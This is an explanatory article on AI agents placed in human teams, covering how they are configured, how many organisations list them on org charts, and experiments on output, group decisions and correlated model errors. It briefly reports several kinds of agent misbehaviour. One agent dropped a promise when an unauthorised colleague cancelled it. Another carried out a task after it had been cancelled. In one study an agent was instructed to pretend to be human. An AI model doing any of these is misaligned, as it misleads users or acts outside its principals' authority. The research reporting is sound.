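# AI agents as members of human teams: effects on collaboration, accountability and trust

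## What is an AI teammate, and how common are they?

An AI teammate is an AI agent that has its own name and role and takes part in a human team's shared work. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take steps towards a goal, such as sending messages or editing files, rather than only answering prompts. By 2025 some companies had also given agents job descriptions, supervisors and places on the organisation chart. Researchers in management, psychology and computer science now study whether teams with such agents work better and make better decisions, how the people in them treat one another, how carefully they check the agent's work, and who answers for its mistakes.

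These questions are hard to settle because two changes usually happen at once. The team gains the software's abilities, and it gains something that people address as a colleague. A program that drafts budgets in seconds will change a finance team whether or not anyone calls it Alex. Giving it a name, a job title and a place in the group chat may have separate effects, but a company that introduces everything on the same day can't tell which change caused which effect.

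### From language model to team member

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own it has no job and no memory of earlier conversations, so developers have to supply both. They start with written instructions, which the model receives before any message from a colleague. These instructions set the agent's persona, meaning its name, role, tone and behaviour. For example, the developers of Google's Team Agent asked for a friendly, social manner so that people would treat it as a teammate, according to *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026).

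An agent's instructions also include workplace rules, and small additions to them can matter a good deal. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a simulated company chat in which a shared assistant promises one person to do something later, such as booking a room once the agenda is final. The assistant has a list of every team member with their title and manager, and twenty tools, one of which lets it wait. A different colleague then cancels the request. OpenAI's model gpt-6.1-sol dropped the promise in 83% of runs when a peer told it to and it had no written rule about who may cancel. Adding one paragraph that allowed only the requester, or someone the requester names, to cancel raised the model's accuracy across all the test situations from 50% to 81%.

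An agent needs accounts and permissions to act. Some agents use a person's account. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, tests an assistant that reads and posts through one employee's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. Its messages appear under that employee's name, and a standing rule forbids it to post on its own initiative. An AI teammate more often has its own account, so colleagues can see which messages came from software, and administrators can grant or remove its access to particular files. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes a product of this kind, in which the company's model Claude joins Slack channels as a team member. Administrators choose which tools and data it can use in each channel, and can read a log of everything it has done and who requested each task.

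An agent's memory comes from stored notes and past messages, which the software feeds back to the model when they seem relevant. In Claude Tag, administrators also set the limits of this memory, so that an agent in the sales channels does not pass what it has stored to one in engineering. Weak record-keeping can lead an agent to act on outdated requests. In trials by Wei and colleagues, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, would acknowledge a cancellation and then carry out the cancelled task a few turns later. It did so in 69% of runs when the requester cancelled the task directly. Keeping a written ledger of the model's promises stopped this kind of error in four of the five models tested with it.

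An agent that receives every message in a group chat also needs rules about when to stay quiet. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces one such set. The agent should reply when someone mentions it or asks it a question, or when it can correct important misinformation. It should stay quiet during banter or when somebody has already answered. It must ask before sending an email. The rules also describe the agent's relation to its owner in groups: "you're a participant --- not their voice, not their proxy". Claude Tag customers can choose an "ambient" setting, under which the agent reports news unprompted and follows up on quiet threads.

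Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, point out that a model update, a new instruction, a wider set of tools or an accumulating memory can each change how an AI agent behaves from one week to the next, sometimes without its users knowing. People change too, but an agent's underlying model can be replaced over a weekend while its name stays the same.

### One invoice, from inbox to signature

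Suppose a mid-sized manufacturer wants help with supplier invoices. This invented example is based on Heath Ledger, a fictional accounts-payable agent that *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses as an illustration. Dana, the finance manager, writes a page of instructions that name the agent Morgan, give it the role of accounts-payable clerk and tell it to keep its messages short and polite. The IT department opens an account with an email address, which lets Morgan read the invoice inbox and the purchase orders and queue payments, but not release money. Morgan keeps a notes file of things it will need later, such as which suppliers bill in dollars. It may write to people unprompted only when a document is missing or an invoice is about to fall due. Dana then adds Morgan to the finance team's org chart, in a box under her own.

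On Monday an invoice arrives for 48 motors at €215 each, €10,320 in all. Morgan extracts the supplier, the amount and the due date, then looks up the order, which lists 48 motors at €205 each, €480 less in total. Morgan drafts a memo recommending a hold and asks Tom, the buyer, for a document that explains the price. Tom sends the supplier's letter announcing a price increase. Morgan saves the new price in its notes, changes its recommendation to "approve" and sends Dana the invoice, the order, the letter and a short summary.

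Dana can open the letter and check that it covers these motors, or she can read only the summary. She can sign, which sends the money out, or reject the packet. She can also escalate, which means asking for another layer of review, in this case from the financial controller, instead of signing off on the work herself.

Suppose the letter was about a different motor. If Dana approves Morgan's packets more often than their accuracy warrants, that is over-reliance, which can happen with any AI system. Tom supplied the letter, Morgan read it and Dana signed. Tom and Dana may each feel less responsible because others shared the task, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. A junior clerk may have noticed the wrong part number on Monday. Whether she mentions it depends partly on the team's psychological safety, the shared belief that members can speak up, disagree or admit mistakes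 without punishment. If Dana tells the auditor that Morgan made the mistake, she has blamed something that nobody can discipline. Wiles and colleagues use the term "accountability wedge" for this gap between who seems responsible for an error and who can face consequences for it.

Dana could have gotten the same memo, with the same mistake, by pasting the documents into a chatbot. She would then have been checking her own draft, but because Morgan is on the org chart, she is checking what looks like a subordinate's work.

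### Tool, assistant, teammate, employee

The words that companies and researchers use for these arrangements overlap, so it helps to fix them.

| Term | Whom it serves | Who starts the work | Standing in the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | One user at a time | The user | None |
| Assistant | One person, who makes the final decision | Usually that person | None, or whatever that person's own account allows |
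| AI teammate | Several people who share a task | Any member, and sometimes the agent | A persona and a role in the team |
| AI employee | A team and usually a supervisor | Any member, or the agent under its standing duties | A formal place, such as a job description or a box on the chart |

The same software can belong in more than one row. Claude Tag serves a whole channel as a teammate, but in a direct message it works much like an assistant, answering one person privately with that person's own tools. Wiles and colleagues make a similar point about AI employees, which often run on the same technology as an agent that one person operates but differ in their formal role and how much authority comes with it.

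Researchers who study "human-AI teams" have used the word "team" less carefully. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) reviewed 54 experiments from 53 papers with the phrase in their titles or keywords. They sorted the experiments by how members' tasks depended on one another, whether members could swap roles, who led, and how communication flowed. The largest group, with 18 of the 54 experiments, consists of what they call AI assistants, where one AI system recommends and one person decides. In a typical case, the system suggests which breed of dog a photograph shows, and the participant accepts or overrules it. The next largest group, with 11 experiments, is closer to ordinary teamwork, with at least three members who do different jobs and depend on each other throughout.

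The review found that a strict definition of an AI teammate would exclude 46% of experiments. Under that definition, the AI system must contribute something the people cannot, and the people must regard it as a teammate. Qadri and colleagues overstate this finding when they cite the review for the claim that nearly half of this literature studies assistants. Hughes and Habli doubt that anyone has yet clearly distinguished tools from teammates, and they question whether categories from all-human teams suit software at all.

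The mixture limits what readers can conclude from the older experiments. A finding about how one person weighs a recommendation may not hold for six people and an agent in a shared channel. Hughes and Habli counted 34 set-ups with just one person and one AI system, which can't show how human colleagues treat each other. Games were also the most common kind of task. The search covered papers only up to April 2025, so it provides little evidence about the agents that companies have put into working teams since then.

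### Replacement, addition and the comparison team

Software served as a crew member well before language models could hold a conversation. In the 2010s, researchers with the US Air Force developed a "synthetic teammate" for simulated three-person drone missions. The software flew the aircraft as pilot and exchanged text messages with a human navigator and a human photographer. It was a model of human thinking written for this one job, with a narrow vocabulary, and it could do far less than a current agent. Hughes and Habli trace a commonly cited definition of human-AI teaming to a 2018 paper about the project. They also describe a later experiment with the same kind of reconnaissance crew, in which an AI was the navigator and people filled the other two roles.

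The drone crews are an example of replacement, where an AI teammate takes the place of a person. The mission needs three members either way, so the natural comparison is with a crew of three people. Addition means adding an agent to a team without removing anyone. A company that gives a two-person sales team an agent, and dismisses nobody, will want to know whether the pair does better with the agent than it did alone.

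An experiment can use the same mixed team to answer both questions and get opposite results. Suppose two people score 60 on some task, three people score 75, and two people with an agent score 68. Against the pair, the agent adds 8 points. Against the trio, it costs 7. Both statements are correct. The gain of 8 bears on whether to buy the agent, the loss of 7 on whether to let it fill a vacancy, and a headline that reports only one of them can mislead a manager who faces the other decision. (The manager would also have to weigh the price of the agent against a salary, which the scores leave out.)

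Group size complicates the first comparison. A third member of any kind brings another source of ideas, but also more messages to read and one more party to rely on. If the mixed team outperforms the pair, some of the gain may come from having three members, and comparing it with a trio of people helps to show how much. Likewise, if people speak less to each other after an agent joins, a researcher needs to know whether they would also have spoken less after a third person joined.

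Neither comparison isolates the effect of the persona. To do that, a researcher has to hold the software's contribution constant and change only its presentation, for instance by giving one team an agent called Morgan and another team the same model as an unnamed tool. Any difference between the teams then can't come from the agent's abilities. Wiles and colleagues did something close to this when they gave managers identical documents and varied only how the drafter was labeled.

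### How many organisations have done this?

The clearest public case of AI employees is BNY, a large US bank. *AI In the Next Phase*, a company statement from late 2025, reports more than 100 "digital employees" with "distinct personas, credentials and supervisors", some of which work alongside people in payment teams. BNY reserves the term for something more than a single agent. Its chief executive, Robin Vince, told Axios in *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) that a digital employee can combine several agents, and that it has a login and an email address so it can work in the bank's systems roughly as a person would. OpenAI likewise says the bank's digital employees have their own identities, access controls and workflows, and that their tasks include checking payment instructions.

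An AI agent called a teammate can have quite a narrow job. Microsoft's *The making of a frontier firm*, a promotional profile of the bank, describes a payments agent that corrects details such as a country code and then submits the payment for a human to review. The bank deliberately limited the agent's scope because a misrouted payment can freeze a very large transfer. An executive at a logistics company described its agent in grander terms, telling Wiles and colleagues that it was "technically an equivalent peer on your team", with a job description and performance targets.

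Anthropic's product is lower on the scale because it joins a channel without needing a place on the org chart. In June 2026, the company said that its internal version created 65% of its product team's code. All these claims come from firms with something to sell or an image to protect. They are good evidence that the practice exists and of what form it takes, but weaker evidence of how well it works.

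The best available numbers on prevalence come from Wiles and colleagues' survey of 1,261 managers. In it, 23% reported that their organisation lists AI agents on organisational or workflow charts, and 31% that its leaders present AI as an employee or teammate. The researchers recruited through a commercial network of experts and accepted only people in private-sector human resources or finance who had at least two years' experience and managed staff or reviewed others' work. About two-thirds were directors, vice-presidents or executives. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* reports that the respondents came from the United States, Canada and the European Union. Roughly 85% were in the United States.

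The 23% figure is a share of managers, not companies, and it probably overstates how common the practice is in the economy as a whole. A fifth of the respondents worked in firms with more than 10,000 employees, and managers at such firms were more likely to report agents on an organisation chart. Most respondents already used language models every week. Wiles and colleagues also cite other surveys in which only 23% to 35% of organisations had adopted AI agents in any form, so it is unlikely that 23% had given them a formal place.

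The wording of the question may account for part of the figure. Managers answered yes or no to a statement about agents on "our org and/or work charts", and a work chart can be a diagram of who handles which step of a process. A "yes" might therefore mean that an agent has a named box beside human colleagues, or that it is a labelled step in a flow diagram. The managers' other answers suggest that the figure includes both. Among managers who reported agents on a chart, 51% said that their organisation frames AI as a teammate and 76% said that it frames AI as a tool. Among the rest, the figures were 24% and 56%. Many organisations evidently use both descriptions, and around half of those with an agent on a chart don't call AI a teammate, by their managers' account.

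## Do teams with an AI teammate produce more and better work?

People who use AI to write or develop ideas tend to produce more work each, or work that judges rate more highly, than people who don't. In tasks that require steering something together from second to second, teams with an AI member have often done worse than all-human teams. Both patterns come from short experiments, and the two largest, run in 2024, used AI models that are now several generations old.

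### One person and an agent against two people

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly paired each of 2,234 people in the United States with another person or an AI agent. They recruited the participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Each pair had 40 minutes to make as many advertisements as it could for a think tank's annual report. The partners shared a chat window and a live draft of the ad. Every ten seconds, the software sent the draft and the conversation to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which could send a message, edit the text, choose or generate a picture, or wait. The agent could do everything a human partner could except submit a finished ad.

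People with an agent submitted 50% more ads each than people in human pairs, but 24% fewer than a pair submitted together. The average person with an agent submitted 5.8 ads, while the average human pair submitted 7.6, or about 3.85 per participant. In total, the 1,258 people with agents made about 7,265 of the 11,024 ads, and the 493 human pairs made the other 3,760 or so.

A manager with two copywriters could take this as a reason to split them up and give each an agent. At these rates, they would make 11.6 ads in 40 minutes instead of 7.6. The case for dismissing one of them is weaker, because the remaining writer, with an agent, would make about a quarter fewer ads than the pair did, for half the wages plus the cost of the agent.

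Even the per-person gain may come partly from the experiment's set-up. Nobody worked alone, so Ju and Aral could not measure how much the agent added to what one person can do. Someone with no partner to consult might also make more than 3.85 ads in 40 minutes. Both members of a human pair also had to confirm each ad before submitting it, while a person with an agent could submit alone. This rule, which has nothing to do with AI, probably slowed the human pairs a little.

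The ads were about equally good overall, with different strengths. On seven-point scales, 1,168 other people rated the text from human-AI pairs 0.32 points higher and the pictures 0.14 points lower, and said they were about equally likely to click on either group's ads. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times and drew 7,546 clicks. The two groups' ads did not differ significantly in click rate, cost per click or how long people then spent reading the report.

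Ju and Aral argue that this tie hides a gain, because ads with better text got more clicks. They estimate that the agent's better writing raised the click rate by about 1%. Only about 0.14% of views led to a click, so that is one or two extra clicks per 100,000 views. They also say in their abstract that the human pairs' better pictures lowered the cost per click, but that link is not statistically significant in their analysis. For an advertiser, then, the agent's main benefit was more ads per worker.

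People with an agent also worked differently. They left 58% of the writing to their partner, compared with 50% in human pairs, where the two partners' shares must average 50%. They made 73% fewer direct edits to the text and sent 56% more messages, a smaller share of which were social. Some of this may come from the agent's instructions to ask before acting, keep the user engaged with questions and pretend to be human. The pretence rarely worked, since 94.5% of the people paired with an agent suspected it was AI or at least did not rule it out. Ju and Aral acknowledge that they can't separate reactions to an AI partner from reactions to the way this one communicated.

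### The Procter & Gamble experiment

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, *Organization Science*, June 2026) reports an experiment at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, that included people working alone. Between May and July 2024, 791 of the company's professionals each spent a day on a real problem from their own business unit, such as baby care or oral care. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one specialist in research and development and one in a commercial role, as the company's early product teams usually do. Expert judges scored the quality of each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing which group it came from.

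| Who did the work | Average quality (standard deviations above baseline) | Proposals in the top tenth | Average length | Rise in positive emotions (standard deviations above baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | Baseline | 5.8% | 381 words | Baseline |
| Two people, no AI | 0.24 | 9.5% | 412 words | 0.27 |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% | 886 words | 0.46 |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% | 925 words | 0.64 |

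A standard deviation measures how widely scores usually spread around their average. The gain of 0.37 standard deviations for people working alone with AI meant that the judges' scores were about 9.6% higher than for people working alone without it. Pairs without AI scored about 6.3% higher than that same group. One person with the chatbot therefore did at least as well as a pair without it, which is the paper's best-known finding.

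The benefit of giving the chatbot to an existing pair is less certain. Pairs with AI scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than pairs without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.24). *The Cybernetic Teammate* also reports that pairs with AI were roughly three times as likely as one person working without AI to produce a proposal in the top tenth. Pairs with AI reached the top tenth 15% of the time, compared with 9.5% for pairs without it, but that difference could also be due to chance.

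The AI-assisted proposals were more than twice as long as the others, and in many of them over three-quarters of the sentences came almost word for word from the chatbot. Their fullness may have impressed the judges. Among people without AI, longer proposals did not score higher. This suggests that length didn't sway the judges at around 400 words, but it doesn't show how they react to 900. An earlier stage, in which everyone listed five initial ideas, gives better evidence that AI improved the work. The ideas from people with AI were already better on average, although these people were worse at picking the best of their own five.

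AI also narrowed the gap between the two professions. The judges rated how technical each proposal was on a seven-point scale. Among people working alone without AI, the research specialists leaned towards technical proposals and the commercial specialists towards marketing ones, but this difference largely disappeared with the chatbot. Proposals from pairs without AI clustered at the technical or the commercial end, perhaps because one partner dominated, and more fell in between when pairs used AI. Employees who seldom worked on new products also gained from the chatbot, but no more than those who did so regularly (among people working alone, the gains were 0.32 and 0.43 standard deviations respectively). Working alone with the chatbot, they did about as well as pairs without AI that included someone experienced in product development.

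Participants rated their emotions before and after the task. Enthusiasm, energy and excitement rose more in both AI groups than among people working alone without AI, and anxiety, frustration and distress fell by about 0.23 standard deviations relative to that group. People working alone with AI reported a larger rise in positive feelings than people who had a human partner and no AI. However, all participants had signed up through a company programme to learn about generative AI, so those who got to use it may have been pleased for that reason. The researchers caution that these are immediate reactions, and that a team with less friction may lose some useful disagreement. People with AI were also 9.2 percentage points less likely to expect their work to place in the top tenth.

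Despite the paper's title, the AI in this experiment was a chatbot with no assigned role in the team. It answered when someone typed a question, and each pair used it on one partner's shared screen. By the earlier definitions, it was a tool or an assistant. The results are therefore good evidence about what a language model's abilities add to product development, but they can't show what happens when a company presents the same software as a colleague, or when an agent starts work on its own or follows up on a task later.

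This also weakens one of the paper's broader claims, an estimate that about 60% of the chatbot's benefit to people working alone came from doing what a human partner would otherwise have done. The researchers compared the 0.37 gain for one person with the 0.15 gain for a pair and attributed the difference to the chatbot substituting for teamwork. They call the split indicative, and there are other ways to explain it. For example, two people who have to agree on every question they put to a chatbot may use it less freely than one person does.

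### More work, but more alike

In both experiments, work produced with AI was more alike than work produced without it. Ju and Aral used a language model to convert each ad's text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. They measured how far each ad lay from the average of its group. Ads from human-AI pairs lay closer to their average than ads from human pairs did, and people who left more of the writing to the agent produced more typical ads. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports the same pattern for product proposals, though only in an endnote.

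The main text of that paper says that AI did not make the ideas more uniform, but this refers to their quality. The gap between each participant's best and worst ideas stayed about as wide with AI as without it. Ideas can differ widely in quality and still have similar content. For example, ten teams could all propose a refillable pack, but only one might work out how to seal it.

The loss of variety matters most when a company collects many ideas to pick the best. If it asks fifty teams and they all consult the same model, it gets less variety to choose from. A company that needs only one competent ad loses little if the ad resembles another firm's. Ju and Aral found no such loss of variety in human-AI pairs whose messages stuck closely to the task. But they did not assign people to write that way, and those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways. Ju and Aral suggest that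 teams brainstorm without AI before bringing it in, but neither experiment tested this.

### When teams with an AI do worse

In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) got a very different result with teams that flew a simulated spacecraft in virtual reality. One pilot steered left and right, another steered up and down, and a third controlled the speed. Each saw a different part of the view, and together they had to fly through a series of rings that got smaller. Ten teams had three newcomers to the task. Another twelve had two newcomers and "Alice", whom the researchers introduced as an advanced AI agent that could talk with them.

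Alice was a human expert speaking through a voice changer. The teams with Alice therefore had a more practised pilot than the other teams, but they still passed significantly fewer rings. The gap was significant on the intermediate and hard rings but not on the easy ones. Over three sessions on separate days, the participants came to trust Alice more and rate her as more helpful, but their teams continued to perform worse than the others.

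The people who flew with Alice talked less, both to her and to each other. Reduced communication can't fully explain the gap between their teams and all-human teams, because the gap was just as clear in rounds where the rules banned talking. These participants also pressed their steering controls more often than people in all-human teams, although Alice's use of her own controls matched a human speed pilot's. Qin and colleagues suggest that the participants were trying to make up for failings they saw in Alice. Each extra correction changes the shared spacecraft's course, and the other pilots have to respond.

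Since a person was flying, the poorer results can't come from the limits of any AI system, even though Qin and colleagues sometimes explain them that way. The experiment is therefore unusually relevant to the effect of a label, but it is weak evidence of one because the researchers ran the all-human teams before the Alice teams, without random assignment. They also excluded 13 of the 23 all-human teams they recruited, mostly for technical faults, but only one of the 13 teams with Alice. If weaker all-human teams were more likely to be excluded, this may explain part of the gap.

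Experiments with real software had similar results. In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) placed automated players in teams playing a Nintendo game. The software played better than people did, but teams did worse with it and made more coordination errors. These losses were largest early on and in teams of low or medium skill, so practice may reduce them. Medical Xpress' *Evaluating human performance in competitive and collaborative human-machine teams* (2023) reports that, in a game like Pong, pairs of people beat pairs made up of a person and an AI player of matched skill.

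Several features of the tasks could explain the contrast with ads and product ideas, and timing is probably the most important. A copywriter can think about the agent's headline and change it five minutes later, or discard a bad one in a few seconds before anyone outside the pair sees it. A pilot has to respond to a partner's move while the spacecraft is still turning. By the time anyone notices a partner's error, it has already changed the course, and the attempt ends if the team misses a ring.

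The tasks also differ in how the work is divided. An agent can write an entire ad while its partner does something else, so the pair's output can rise even if the two hardly coordinate. In the spacecraft task, no one can fly alone, and an excellent speed pilot is of little use to a team that steers badly. Skill at one's own part is not enough there, which fits the Super Mario result. Qin and colleagues also found no gap on the easy rings, which fits too, because those rings leave more room for poor coordination. But smaller rings also demand more precision from each pilot, so comparing ring sizes doesn't isolate the effect of coordination.

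These explanations remain untested because the experiments also differ in software, team size and comparison group. A manager can still use them to compare a task with those in the experiments. Dana's invoice work in the earlier example resembles the ad task, since she can read Morgan's memo at her own pace and reject it before any money moves. A live negotiation in which an agent speaks up is more like the spacecraft task.

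### Whether the second person was dispensable

The Procter & Gamble results don't justify replacing two people with one person and a chatbot, even for the single day they cover. Although one person with a chatbot may match two people without one, two people with AI reached the top tenth about twice as often as one person with AI (15% against 7.7%). This difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06), but it shouldn't be ignored, because the company cared most about its best ideas.

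*The Cybernetic Teammate* also leaves open whether people gain lasting knowledge from working with a chatbot, because its task lasted only one day. The participants had been at the company for an average of 10 to 12 years and had presumably learned some of what they knew from colleagues in other departments. A commercial specialist with that experience may be able to tell when a chatbot's technical suggestion is silly. A new hire who always works alone with a chatbot may produce equally balanced proposals without learning enough to judge them.

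The experiment had no illnesses, holidays or resignations either. Suppose a chemist and a marketer spend six months developing a new toothpaste, and the marketer leaves. The chemist still knows which flavours they tried and why they dropped the cheaper tube. If the marketer had worked alone with an AI system, the company could give the stored conversations to a successor, but these would leave out anything the marketer knew but never typed, such as a supplier's remark over lunch or a private doubt.

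Finally, once a proposal is written, laboratories have to test the product, factories have to make it and sales staff have to persuade shops to stock it. A research specialist who helped write the proposal can explain it to the laboratory and is more likely to defend it when the first test fails. Most of the experiment's pairs were strangers who met online for a day, so they spent time getting to know each other but stopped before they could benefit from it. People with AI might also improve over a longer period, since most of them had little practice with chatbots. A fairer test would follow both arrangements and compare how many products reached shops.

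## Do groups with an AI teammate make better decisions?

In experiments, groups have made better decisions with an AI teammate that knew all the facts their members collectively had. When the AI knew only some of the facts, or only ran the discussion, people tended to share more information, but their decisions improved in just one of three experiments. Asking several agents for their opinions adds less than it seems to, because agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

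### Facts that only one person knows

Psychologists often study group decisions with a task called a hidden profile, in which a group can find the best option only by pooling what its members know. Suppose three managers are hiring an accountant and count every strength equally. All three know that Iris has audit experience and excellent references. Each also knows a different strength of the other candidate, Paul. One knows that he rebuilt a billing system, another that he speaks German, and the third that he can start on Monday. Each manager sees two strengths for Iris and one for Paul, so a quick vote goes to Iris, even though together they know three strengths for Paul.

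Talking often doesn't solve this, because groups mostly discuss what everyone already knows. This is partly because a fact that more people know has more chances to be mentioned. If each manager has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all three know comes up 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³), while a fact that only one knows comes up 50% of the time. Paul's three strengths, each known to only one manager, would all come up in one meeting in eight.

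There are also social reasons, which *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) draws from earlier research. Groups often bargain over their first preferences instead of comparing facts. People also trust a fact more when somebody else can confirm it, and nobody else can confirm what the manager says about Paul's German.

Researchers can therefore measure separately how many private facts come up and whether the group picks the best candidate. An AI teammate may improve the discussion without improving the choice.

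### When the AI holds the facts

Zercher and colleagues asked 215 students in 81 teams to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate, Gamma, had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. Most of Gamma's good points were private facts, so Gamma looked weak to most members at first. The students had ten minutes to memorise their own facts and then talked face to face for up to half an hour.

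Some teams also had a chatbot on a laptop. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers named it Alex and introduced it as "part of the team". They either added Alex to a team of three and gave it all 40 facts, or replaced the third member with Alex and gave it only that person's facts. They didn't tell the students how many of the facts Alex had.

| Team | Private facts that came up | Teams that followed Alex's advice | Teams that chose Gamma |
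|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 39% | No AI | 28% |
| Three people and Alex, with every fact | 79% | 79% | 68% |
| Two people and Alex, with one member's facts | 58% | 41% | 29% |

A random pick would be right 25% of the time, so only the teams with a fully informed Alex did much better than chance. The teams in which Alex replaced a person heard about 50% more private facts than the all-human teams but chose no better.

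The success of the fully informed Alex is less surprising than it looks. The researchers had told the chatbot to compare candidates by their good and bad points, so it had everything it needed to recommend Gamma. It also had the facts in writing, while the students relied on memory. But the teams that succeeded seem to have wanted more than a recommendation. Of the 22 teams that got Alex to list all its facts, 18 chose Gamma, compared with one of the other six. (Teams that asked for the full list may also have been more careful in general.)

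Alex had only one member's facts and recommended a wrong candidate, as a person with the same facts probably would have. Most teams rejected the advice, but they then usually returned to what they had preferred before the discussion. All eight teams that correctly chose Gamma had a member who already favoured Gamma. Zercher and colleagues suggest that the students distrusted Alex's private facts because nobody else could confirm them, although the students repeatedly asked for these facts and discussed them at length. On the final choice, Alex did about as well as the student it replaced.

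An agent at work falls somewhere between these two versions of Alex. It can search every file it has permission to open, which may be more than any colleague has read. But if only one manager knows that Paul speaks German and has never written it down, the agent can't use that fact until the manager mentions it.

### When the AI only runs the discussion

An AI teammate can also act as a facilitator, keeping the discussion going without offering facts of its own. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI facilitator with 1,475 people in 281 groups. Five members of each group had ten minutes to choose one of three invented cities for a sporting event. Every member's own facts favoured the same wrong city. Each group had no facilitator, a written reminder to share information, a sixth person as facilitator, or OpenAI's GPT-4o, which posted a message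 every 90 seconds.

The AI facilitator got more people to contribute. It often called on quiet members by name, and in 61% of its groups everybody contributed at least one new fact, compared with 39% of groups without help. Its groups also brought up about three more of the 30 facts on average. But only 23% of them chose the best city, compared with 31% of the groups without help, a difference that could be due to chance. The human facilitators, who had no special training, made no significant difference to either the sharing of facts or the choice of city.

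Alsobay and colleagues also worked out which city each group would have chosen if it had simply added up the good and bad points its members mentioned. 63% of the groups with the AI facilitator would have picked the best city, compared with 60% of the groups without help. Many groups therefore had enough information but didn't use it. Their choices depended much more on what they heard about their early favourite than on what they heard about the best city. The two percentages are so close that few of the extra facts can have been decisive.

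A different kind of facilitator had more success in a later experiment. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 414 people in groups of three choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Their facilitator, which used GPT-5, wasn't given the candidates' ratings either. After each message, it could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for an alternative, but it posted only if it judged one of these useful enough. A third of the groups had one facilitator that wrote to everyone, a third had a separate one for each member that wrote to them privately, and a third had none.

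Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (33%) agreed on the best candidate. With either kind of facilitator, 26 of 46 did (57%). Groups with a shared facilitator also revealed more private facts about the best candidate, 2.3 on average compared with 1.7 without a facilitator. Groups with private facilitators revealed 1.9, a difference that could be due to chance, but they spent less time repeating what everybody knew. Private facilitators therefore led to better choices without a clear rise in private facts, whereas in Alsobay and colleagues' experiment more facts came up but the choices did not improve.

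Part of this success may come from how the researchers counted it. A group was correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. If two members already favoured the best candidate, a facilitator could turn a failure into a success by helping them persuade the third. That is useful, but it doesn't change which candidate most of the group prefers.

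The task was also easier in one respect, because each member's facts pointed to a different candidate and so one person had reason to support the best candidate from the start. Nobody in Alsobay and colleagues' groups had such a reason. Zercher and colleagues' results suggest that early support matters, since nearly all the correct teams without a fully informed Alex had an early supporter of Gamma. The newer model and its better-timed messages may also have helped, but no experiment has yet separated these explanations. All these groups met once to settle a question with a known answer, which a real hiring committee doesn't have.

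### Why several agents are not several opinions

A company might ask several agents and take a vote, hoping for a better decision. The case for voting rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. If every voter is right more than half the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Suppose three such agents are each right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time.

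Now suppose two of the three always agree. They form a majority whatever the third thinks, so the group is right 70% of the time, no more often than either of them would be alone.

Agents built on the same model come close to this second situation. If the model tends to misread a certain kind of contract clause, two agents built on it will probably both misread it, even if they have different names and job titles. Adding such agents to a human team can make its decisions worse. Suppose two people who are each right 80% of the time vote alongside three agents that always agree with each other and are right 70% of the time. The agents win every vote, so the team is right 70% of the time, less often than either person alone.

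Runs of the same model vary somewhat, so a vote among them can still correct an occasional mistake. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites earlier work in which voting over a model's repeated attempts improved its answers on several reasoning tasks. But if the model makes the same mistake almost every time, adding more copies won't correct it and will make it look better supported.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If models of the same accuracy had made independent mistakes, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

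Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with a standard formula, k / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between two models' mistakes. This correlation is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

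The size of the loss depends on the task. The panel fell 22 percentage points short of independent voting on the first set of questions, but only about 8 points short on an easier set. In the first set, Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. People often disagree about some of those sentences, so a few of the shared "mistakes" may be reasonable readings.

Errors overlap even more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of models from three leading companies had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*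 (2025) found that more accurate models overlapped more in their mistakes.

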